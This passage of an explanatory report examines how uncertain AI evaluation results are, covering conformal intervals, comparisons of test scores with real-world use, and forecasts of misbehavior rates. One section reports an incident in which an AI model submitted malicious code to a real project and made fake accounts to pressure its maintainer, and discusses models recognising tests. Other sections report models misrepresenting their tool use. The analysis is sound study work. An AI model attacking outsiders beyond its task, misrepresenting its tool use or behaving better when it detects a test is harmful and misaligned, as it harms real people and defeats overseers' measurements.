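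Coverage was within 2 percentage points of 98% on four of the six test sets. That is a good result, though 96% coverage would mean twice as many AI models above the limit as intended. On difficult mathematics problems, more than 2% of the newer AI models exceeded the limit because training methods had improved. Zhang and colleagues also scored the limits with *pinball loss*, a proper scoring rule for such limits. At the 98% level, it penalizes a score above the limit 49 times as heavily as one equally far below. The loss was about a fifth lower than for a limit that ignored the amount of computing used in training. They tested only amounts of computing already seen in the earlier period, so the result is weak evidence about AI models trained with much more.

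Researchers can also predict some of an AI model's scores from its others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores of 84 AI models on 133 test sets. They predicted scores for 27 newly released models using only data on earlier models and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

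The last figure is too optimistic because the calculation counts each known score as a prediction with no error. If an AI model has 25 scores and ten are known, the median of all 25 errors is the third smallest error among the 15 scores that were actually predicted. The experiment also shows that the choice of earlier AI models matters, since data from the oldest third of the list predicted the newest third worse than data from the middle third did.

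### Widening intervals from past errors

When stated intervals turn out to be overconfident, the analyst can use the recorded errors to widen them. *Conformal prediction* does this without assuming that the errors follow a bell-shaped curve. In its simplest form, the analyst takes $n$ past predictions, ranks their errors from smallest to largest, and uses the error at rank

$$\lceil (n+1)\times \text{stated coverage} \rceil$$

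as the margin for the next prediction. The brackets mean rounding up. With 20 past errors, a 90% interval uses the 19th smallest. If the next case is *exchangeable* with the past ones, meaning that any order of the 21 cases was equally likely, its error has the same chance of taking each of the 21 ranks. It will be among the lowest 19 at least 90% of the time.

In the case with 13 hits out of 20, the analyst could divide each error by its stated margin. If the 19th smallest of these ratios is 1.8, the analyst should multiply every future margin by 1.8. The analyst can't then use the same 20 families to show that the repair worked, because the factor was chosen to fit them.

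The guarantee holds on average over many sets of 20 past cases, but 20 is few enough that for any particular set, there is about a 5% chance that the repaired intervals have a true coverage below 78%. A 95% interval has to use the largest of the 20 errors. A 99% interval would need a 21st error, which doesn't exist, so the method gives an interval of unlimited width. A finite 99% interval requires at least 99 past cases.

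Intervals can also have good coverage on average but poor coverage where it matters most. If 90% of the cases are short tasks and 10% are long ones, intervals that contain every result for the short tasks and none for the long ones have 90% coverage. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore calculate conformal intervals and also estimate the risk of each prediction. They treat a prediction as risky when several methods disagree about it, or when few similar AI models and test sets have scores. The 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated risk had a median error of 1.8 points, compared with about 4.6 overall.

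Conformal prediction can't correct an error that the held-out data share with the data used for fitting. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be wrong, but the predicted chance of passing each task would stay the same, and so would every cross-validation score. A grader that passes bad work or a scaffold that limits an AI model's performance would also affect the fitted and held-out results alike.

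Longer tasks raise a similar problem. Version 1.1 of METR's suite had no tasks over 30 hours, so held-out families from it can't be used to measure how difficulty changes beyond that length. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could level off again for longer tasks, or rise more steeply.

The assumption of exchangeability fails whenever developers change how they train new AI models. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) build prediction intervals for untested models and include a random difference between model families such as Llama and Qwen, which covers ordinary variation between developers. But past families are not a random sample of future ones, and a model trained in a new way may differ from all of them by more than they differ from one another.

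Forecasters can partly adapt by adding each new AI model's error to the record and giving recent errors more weight. On the mathematics problems, this would have raised the limit only after the first group of AI models had exceeded it. For a dangerous ability, the first AI model to exceed the forecast may be the one whose performance the developer most needed to predict.

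## Comparing test results with what happens in use

Finding errors in a test's grader, set-up or choice of tasks requires comparing the test's prediction with what the AI model does in real use, because held-out data can't reveal those errors.

### Designing the comparison

Suppose the developer with the 6% harmful-answer rate releases its AI model and then finds that real users get harmful answers to 1.5% of their harmful requests. The test may have predicted badly, or the two figures may measure different things. To tell which, the developer needs to record, before release, the quantity it is predicting (for example, harmful answers per harmful request rather than per conversation), the users and period the prediction covers, the grader, and an interval. After release, the developer runs the same grader on a random sample from those users and that period.

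The sample from real use has its own sampling error. If the standard errors are 1.1 points for the test and 1.2 for the sample, the difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{1.1^2+1.2^2} \approx 1.6$ points. A gap of up to about 3.2 points could then be due to chance.

For a larger gap, the developer can change one thing at a time. If real users' requests produce a 2% rate when run through the original test set-up, then

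$$\frac{\text{observed}}{\text{predicted}} = \frac{1.5}{6} = \underbrace{\frac{2}{6}}_{\text{different requests}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1.5}{2}}_{\text{different set-up}}.$$

Most of this error comes from the choice of prompts. Errors in the two factors can also cancel, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that both were right.

The definition of a failure can also change between testing and use. If the developer narrowed its policy on harmful answers after the test, it should regrade the 500 old responses under the new policy. If 12 of them fail instead of 30, it should compare the failure rate in use with a prediction of 2.4% rather than 6%.

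### Would the maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems mentioned earlier, counts a solution as correct if it passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) also has to accept it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models, without being told who or what had written them.

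Maintainers also disagree with one another and with their own past decisions. To allow for this, METR had them review 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. They accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with 34.9 points below without it.

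The standard error treats the 68% as exact, though it comes from only 47 solutions and has a 95% interval from about 54% to 80%. Including that uncertainty would widen the interval for the gap from 19–29 points to roughly 16–33. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Three projects are too few to say much about the average gap elsewhere, although the gap was in the same direction in all three.

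The choice of standard has an even larger effect on time horizons. METR calculated a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 using the automatic tests, but only about 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions. The problems in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths, so neither figure is precise.

METR had made a smaller comparison in 2025, when its own staff reviewed one AI model's work on 18 tasks. These tasks were much harder than those in the larger comparison, with human solutions averaging more than 500 lines of code instead of about 17. The AI model passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but the reviewers considered none of its solutions ready to merge. With only 18 tasks, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 15%.

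Neither study measures the most that AI models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the larger study dates from September 2025. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject anything that failed the automatic tests. This seems reasonable, since a check of 27 problems found only one where a valid solution had failed the tests.

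### A forecast speed-up that became a slowdown

Even code that a maintainer would accept may not save anyone time. In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI tools on.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer on tasks when they could use it, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster, so a survey of users would also have been wrong about the effect.

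The leading AI models of early 2025 could solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which is part of why the trial's result surprised METR and other experts. But that score doesn't measure time saved. A developer using AI has to write instructions, wait, and check and repair the output, and a model that solves half of a set of isolated problems may not save enough time to make up for that work. The trial's result applies to early-2025 tools and to developers who already knew their projects unusually well.

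METR ran a follow-up with newer tools and found signs of a speed-up. Among developers returning from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, they took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change, but METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger because some developers declined to take part, or left out certain tasks, when they expected AI to speed up that work (*Progress Report*, 2026).

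Suppose AI halves the time for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the average saving is 25%. If developers leave out half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the other half make up a third of the remaining tasks, and the measured saving falls to 17%. Random assignment can't correct this because developers choose the tasks before they are randomized.

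Some developers also ran several agents at once. If three agents each take an hour on different tasks while the developer supervises them, it isn't clear how much of the developer's hour to count towards each task. Running agents in parallel changes what "time per task" means, and a larger trial would have the same problem. METR now considers this trial design unreliable for measuring speed-ups and is looking for alternatives, such as analysing the records of agents' work.

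### Success rates inside AI companies

AI companies can also measure how often agents succeed at tasks their own staff delegate to them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives estimated success rates by how long the tasks would take a person.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

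The rates vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished AI models. If researchers delegated only monitoring and writing this code, raising the share of monitoring from 20% to 50% would lift the overall rate from 36% to 52%, even if the agents did not improve. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegated, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026).

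Success rates also depend on what counts as success. OpenAI had published an earlier set of rates in September. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, il tirocinante di ricerca AI è realtà*, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. A success rate that includes those tasks could be more than twice as high as one that counts only unaided work, so a reader can't combine the September and November figures into one trend without checking what each counts.

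### A gap of 33 to 41 times

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues from these data that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work. He puts the 80% horizon for delegated tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google DeepMind. The OpenAI figure corrects for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, which would otherwise count as failures by the agent. He says METR-style horizons are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google DeepMind figure.

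Those multiples imply METR-style 80% horizons of about 9 hours and 6 hours. Naam derived both figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. METR measured neither, and the highest measured 80% horizon he cites is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. The gap therefore includes any error in his extrapolation.

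The main reply is that the two kinds of horizon measure human time differently. METR's testers start without knowing the project, and METR accepts that employees of AI companies would be faster. Naam estimates this difference at up to tenfold. Dividing by ten leaves a gap of 3.3 times for OpenAI and 4.1 times for Google.

Stricter standards for success could account for the rest. In METR's comparison, replacing automatic tests with maintainers' decisions cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon about sixfold. That figure is for a 50% success rate and an older AI model, and the two corrections may overlap, so multiplying them would be unwise. But differences this large could explain the gap, so the gap doesn't show that METR mismeasured performance on its own tasks.

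METR's human times have other problems besides the choice between outsiders and insiders. Witkin, who objects that the sample is small and biased, puts it at about three successful attempts per task. He also argues that hourly pay rewarded testers for working slowly, though METR's bonuses for finishing quickly should have reduced that incentive. His point about realism seems stronger. On the messier half of METR's original tasks, which were more like real work, none of the AI models then tested passed more than 30%.

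Naam also argues that horizons in the workplace are growing much more slowly than the charts predict. A constant difference in human times can't explain this, because it wouldn't change the growth rate.

A rough check using OpenAI's published rates is to place the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and draw METR's logistic curve through both points.

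| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon barely grew, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon doubled about every 5 months. METR's own estimate of the doubling time for AI models released since 2023 was 131 days, a little over 4 months. The two horizons grew at different rates because the fitted slope fell from 1.0 to 0.66, so success came to depend less on task length. If researchers delegated vaguer or harder tasks as agents improved, that could have lowered the success rate on short tasks and kept the 80% horizon down.

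The 80% figures also come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it. If the October success rate on tasks of two to four hours were 43% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 6 minutes and Naam's multiple of 33 would become almost 100. At 49%, the horizon would be 31 minutes and the multiple would be 17. A fit that included success rates on shorter tasks would be less sensitive to such small changes. The precise multiple deserves little weight, but Naam is right that a METR horizon of several hours doesn't mean a company can safely delegate several hours of its own work.

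### Novices in a biology laboratory

Safety testers worry that AI models could help untrained people make biological weapons. They often test for this risk with written questions, and AI models do very well on them. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities.

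*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a preregistered randomised trial that gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks.

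In the trial, 4 of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the other group (6.6%). The standard formula gives a difference of −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +6. This interval is approximate because so few people succeeded. The result is consistent with AI having no effect or with it roughly doubling the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group.

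Other outcomes slightly favored AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, including 68.8% against 55.3% for growing cells. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

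The written test and the trial are consistent, because an AI model can answer test questions correctly while a novice using it asks the wrong question, misreads the reply or lacks the manual skill to act on it. A developer who used the written score to predict novices' success would have expected a much larger benefit than the trial found. The trial took place between June and August 2025, so it can't rule out a substantial benefit from the much stronger AI models of late 2026.

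### Predicting misbehavior from real conversations

Developers can predict how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary chat, then measure the same rate once people are using it. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI removed identifying details from users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in these responses and later in real ChatGPT conversations with the new model.

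Their main test used GPT-5.4. They registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed | Observed ÷ predicted |
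|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

In "calculator hacking", an AI model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The method correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it also predicted a fall in calculator hacking, which instead rose threefold.

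Of the 20 observed rates, 15 were within a factor of two of the prediction, and 19 were within a factor of four. This accuracy is useful for deciding which problems need attention. But Williams and colleagues found that the method's average score was no better than that of a forecast that assumed GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. The method was more accurate than this forecast for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

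They also compared the method with OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, which come from conversations where earlier AI models misbehaved. Across three releases, there were 13 cases where the rate for a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the challenging prompts predicted 7.

Williams and colleagues could see their own mistakes because they had written their predictions down in advance. They had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that made their method look better. They also found a mistake in the forecasts based on challenging prompts. The corrections raised the p-value for the simulation's advantage over those forecasts from 0.006 to 0.047. Because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, they no longer treat that result as confirmatory.

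The predictions were single figures without prediction intervals. 95% intervals for sampling error in both the predictions and the outcomes would have contained about 11 of the 20 outcomes, whereas calibrated ones would be expected to contain 19. This rough estimate assumes that each prediction came from 200,000 simulated responses, about as many as the GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, and each outcome from 700,000 real ones. For calculator hacking, the predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would then be only three or four simulated cases, but sampling error still could not plausibly explain the difference from the observed rate of 35.2.

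Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release period to find where the errors came from. This removed any difference in what users asked, but most of the largest errors remained. The researchers attribute these mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, including how tools worked. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own simulation more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

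Outside researchers usually can't see a company's private conversations, but they can use public collections such as WildChat, described earlier. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, their predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. An error of 2.4 times is still small enough to separate common problems from rare ones.

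As with held-out data, a mistake that the grader makes both before and after release would not show up in these comparisons. The study also left out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files, and it simulated only one response at a time.

### When an AI model notices the test

Using real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It identified 99 to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests. It identified only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% of real conversations it mistook for tests.

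An AI model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Suppose it misbehaves at a rate $f$ when it doesn't recognise the test and never when it does. If it recognises a share $a$ of the test cases, the measured rate is

$$(1-a)f.$$

If an AI model recognises 80% of the cases as tests and never fails in those, a true failure rate of 5% appears as 1%. A result with no failures also becomes much weaker evidence. If 300 independent runs produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. But if the model recognised the test in 270 of those runs, the other 30 support a bound of only 9.5%.

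A test can also overstate the risk, because an AI model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do something that it would avoid if it thought real people were involved. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 seemed at first to fit this explanation. During a cybersecurity test with internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

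Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated persona. If that belief caused the attack, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. They stopped the replay just before the attack and edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test.

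Even with all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. Yet after about four edits, when the researchers asked it separately, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, Wilson interval 4% to 30%).

So a tester can't safely discard a bad result just because the AI model called its target simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was probably using "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it continue. Part of their evidence is that all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. But the replays were themselves simulations, and Mythos 5 may have had doubts about them that it did not express.

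Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight AI models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's later models did so much more often. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the drop came from better behavior and how much from recognizing the test.

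OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs its output described the tool results as fabricated. Its rate in real use could be lower if it attacked because it treated the scenario as fake, or higher if it held back because it treated the scenario as a possible test. A confidence interval around 32% would not account for either possibility.

Other reported rates for Mythos 5 measure different things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the institute's 43 original runs, or 21%, with a Wilson interval from 11% to 35%. This rate counts several kinds of action, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were switched off. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the attack from a particular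 point in the record, Mythos 5 began it in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other AI models. The 83% applies only after events have reached that point, and the 60% applies to scenarios that begin after earlier attempts have failed. None of these rates is an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack someone in ordinary use.

### Which intervals failed?

A later measurement can discredit an interval only if the interval was for the same quantity. Very few of these comparisons met that condition.

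| Comparison | What the tester or forecaster had stated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Code accepted by maintainers | Score for passing automatic tests, with no interval for acceptance | About 24 points lower after adjustment |
| Developers' time with AI | Forecast of 24% less time, with no interval | 19% more time; the trial's interval excludes the forecast |
| Delegated work at AI companies | METR intervals for its own tasks, with none for company work | Much shorter horizons, with different human times and standards |
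| Novices in the laboratory | Written test scores, with no interval for practical success | No clear benefit, and a wide interval |
| 20 known kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4 | Predicted rates, with no prediction intervals | About 9 outside rough intervals for sampling error |
| New kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4 | None more common than about 0.003% of responses | The audit found none |
| Attacks by Mythos 5 | Rates in tests and replays, with no interval for ordinary use | No comparable rate from ordinary use |

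Of the statements made in advance, only the one about new kinds of misbehavior set a numerical limit, and it held, provided the audit was as sensitive as Williams and colleagues assumed. The developers' forecast and the predicted rate of calculator hacking, each given as a single number, were the most clearly wrong.

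## Writing an uncertainty statement and judging one

Most papers that introduce a test set for AI models don't state any uncertainty in their results. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 such papers from six leading conferences, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review ends in 2024, the year Miller published his formulas, so the share may have risen since. But in 2026 Yu and colleagues found much the same pattern in safety test sets. The 16.0% also depends on how the experts read each paper. Pairs of reviewers coded 46 papers separately, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

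Even with intervals, many of these results would be hard to interpret. The usual formula assumes random sampling, but only 17.1% of the test sets used any random sampling, and 7.0% used it alone. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of papers gave evidence that the test measures what it is meant to measure. Only 31.2% compared the test with a more realistic setting, and a tester needs that sort of evidence to estimate transfer error.

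### What published error bars mean

Developers' charts now show error bars more often, but readers can rarely tell what the bars represent. In Stats for Evals' *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, the computer scientist Ian Arawjo looked at how several publishers draw them. The table combines his findings with results described earlier.

| Publisher and result | Range given | Main errors left out |
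|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, benchmark charts | Bars from "bootstrap sampling within problems", with no confidence level | Set-up, and probably the choice of problems |
| Google DeepMind, accuracy of a mathematics system | Standard errors | Set-up, transfer to other problems |
| Scale AI, leaderboard | A "range" with no definition | Unclear |
| Epoch AI, interactive charts | Standard errors, labelled in only two views | Set-up, transfer to other tasks |
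| METR, time horizons | 95% intervals from resampling task families, tasks and attempts | Shape of the curve, shared errors in human times |
| OpenAI, predicted misbehavior of GPT-5.4 | None | All, including sampling error |
| UK AISI, attacks by Mythos 5 | None for ordinary use | Whether the AI model recognised the test, transfer to real use |

A bar that extends one standard error to either side of a score contains the true value only about 68% of the time, even if sampling error is the only error. On a chart, it can look identical to a 95% interval. Many readers treat bars that don't overlap as proof of a difference, but the strength of the evidence depends on which kind of bar is shown. If two independent scores have bars of equal length that just touch, two equally good AI models would differ by at least that much about 16% of the time when the bars are standard errors, and about 0.6%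 of the time when they are 95% intervals.

Arawjo points out that it is unclear from Anthropic's label whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. The words "within problems" suggest that the program resampled only the attempts at each problem. If so, the bars apply only to benchmark accuracy and are too narrow for generalised accuracy.

METR's report was the only one Arawjo came across that used 95% intervals as error bars. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) also explained the intervals in plain language, saying that for Claude Opus 4.5, redrawing the tasks would give a horizon below the interval's lower end 2.5% of the time. Its author added that he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Kinniment and colleagues have since given robustness checks their own section in METR's November update.

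When testers can't calculate a useful interval, they often give a warning in words. METR (2026) described the data from its second trial of AI coding tools as "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up had grown, and added that the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST cautioned against overinterpreting early results from its new testing programme because it has few datasets and tasks. METR's warning is more useful because it gives the likely direction of the error.

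### Official guidance

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has drafted NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, and a final version does not seem to have appeared. The draft's opening practices are to define the objective of a test and then choose test sets that meet it, which is close to naming a target quantity.

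A best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), excludes the interpretation of results from its scope and refers readers to the NIST draft for advice on testing agents.

NIST AI 800-3, the statistical modeling document described earlier, covers sampling error in much more detail. For errors outside the statistical model, testers can borrow a method that NIST and other measurement institutes use for physical quantities.

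### The parts of a full statement

As an example, take an AI model that completes 70% of 230 cyberattack tasks. A full statement of its uncertainty would have four parts:

1. **The target quantity.** "Cyber ability" is too vague. "The share of tasks of this kind that the AI model completes with the tools an attacker would give it" is specific enough for someone to check.
2. **The sampling interval.** For 230 independent tasks, the standard error is 3 points and the 95% interval runs from 64% to 76%. The tester should also give the number of clusters, and use clustered standard errors if the tasks are related.
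3. **The omitted errors.** Each one needs a size and a direction, or an admission that the tester doesn't know.
4. **A combined range,** or the reason there isn't one.

The third part takes the most work. The tester can sometimes measure an error directly, for example by running some tasks with a second scaffold or having people regrade a sample. Published experiments on similar tests can suggest how large set-up effects are. The tester may have to rely on informed judgment to estimate how well the results transfer to new tasks.

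### Combining measured and judged errors

Metrologists, who study measurement, have a standard way to combine such errors. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, an international guide first published in 1993, calls a component of uncertainty *Type A* if its estimate comes from statistical analysis of repeated observations, and *Type B* if its estimate comes from any other source, such as a manufacturer's specification, earlier data or experience. The labels describe the method of estimation, so even a consistent bias can have a Type A estimate if the tester measured it in an experiment.

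The method expresses every component as a standard deviation. Suppose the tester thinks a different set-up could shift the score by up to 5 points either way, and that every shift in that range is equally likely. The standard deviation is then the limit divided by √3, or about 3 points. Suppose the tester is also 95% sure that the transfer error is under 8 points, and thinks small errors are more likely than large ones. The standard deviation for transfer is then about half the limit, or 4 points.

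| Error | Source of the estimate | Type | Standard deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Results on 230 tasks | A | 3 points | 25% |
| Set-up | Judged limit of 5 points | B | 3 points | 25% |
| Grading | Human labels on a sample | A | 1.5 points | 6% |
| Transfer to new tasks | Judged 95% range of 8 points | B | 4 points | 44% |

If the errors are independent, their variances add:

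$$\sqrt{3^2+3^2+1.5^2+4^2}=\sqrt{36.25}\approx 6.0.$$

The 95% margin doubles from 6 points to 12, and the range widens from 64–76% to 58–82%. The wider range is a 95% range only if the judged components are about right.

The table also helps the tester decide how to spend the budget. Running four times as many tasks would halve the sampling error but reduce the combined margin only from 11.8 points to 10.6. Removing all grading error would reduce the combined margin to 11.4. Halving the transfer error, perhaps by testing on a sample of real attack attempts, would reduce the combined margin to 9.7.

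### When adding squares gives the wrong answer

Errors with a shared cause are not independent. Suppose the tester chose only tasks that a program can grade. Such tasks may be tidier than real ones, and the program may also accept work that would fail in practice, so the grading and transfer errors would tend to rise together. If $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between errors $i$ and $j$, and $u_i$ is the standard deviation of error $i$, the combined variance is

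$$u^2=\sum_i u_i^2+2\sum_{i<j} r_{ij}u_iu_j.$$

If the correlation were 1, the highest possible value, the 1.5 points for grading and the 4 for transfer would add directly to 5.5, and the margin for the whole test would rise from 11.8 points to 13.6.

Adding the squared errors and centering the margin on the original score is also wrong when the tester knows the direction of a bias. A weak scaffold, for example, usually makes a model score below its ability. If the tester thinks it lowered the score by anything from 0 to 10 points, the average correction is 5 points, with a standard deviation of about 3. The tester should move the estimate from 70% to 75% and apply the 12-point margin there, giving 63–87%. Leaving the estimate at 70% would put the upper end 5 points too low. A tester who can't defend a particular correction can call the result a lower bound.

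An analyst can also easily count an error twice. METR's bootstrap already includes much of the random scatter in human times, so a separate component for human times should include only the errors that the tasks share. A logarithmic scale is better for combining errors that multiply the result, such as a factor of two in a time horizon, and errors in very low failure rates, where a symmetrical margin could extend below zero.

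### METR's two ranges for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a statistical range and a judged range for two related claims. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They measured progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score that Naam used. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

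METR concludes more broadly that Anthropic is improving its AI models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR "would not be surprised" if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. This judgment also draws on interviews and internal data.

The judged range is wider, as it should be for a broader claim, but METR doesn't state the range's coverage. Assuming the extra width comes only from errors outside the statistical interval, those errors have a typical size of about 15% if METR meant a 95% range and about 33% if it meant an 80% range. These estimates are rough because METR had other evidence besides the index.

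The published checks fit the larger figure better. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analysis choices and was 1.4 when METR included AI models from all developers. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their AI models more closely to the tests.

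The result also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. A few weeks earlier, the system card for Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

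Critics have also questioned the shape of the trend. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, Ord gets growth only 1.4 times as fast as before. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast also fits METR's graph well.

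Ord's 1.4 is outside the confidence interval, which is possible because the interval doesn't cover the choice between a jump and a steeper line. In METR's defence, Rodriguez cites the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who points out that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the main part that Anthropic had not redacted.

METR's summary lists the errors its interval leaves out, grouped by direction. The true acceleration may be lower than estimated because the index favors tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow. It may be higher because some growth rates have risen recently, or because the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. The summary gives no sizes for these errors, so a reader can't combine them with the interval.

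### Comparing a result with a safety threshold

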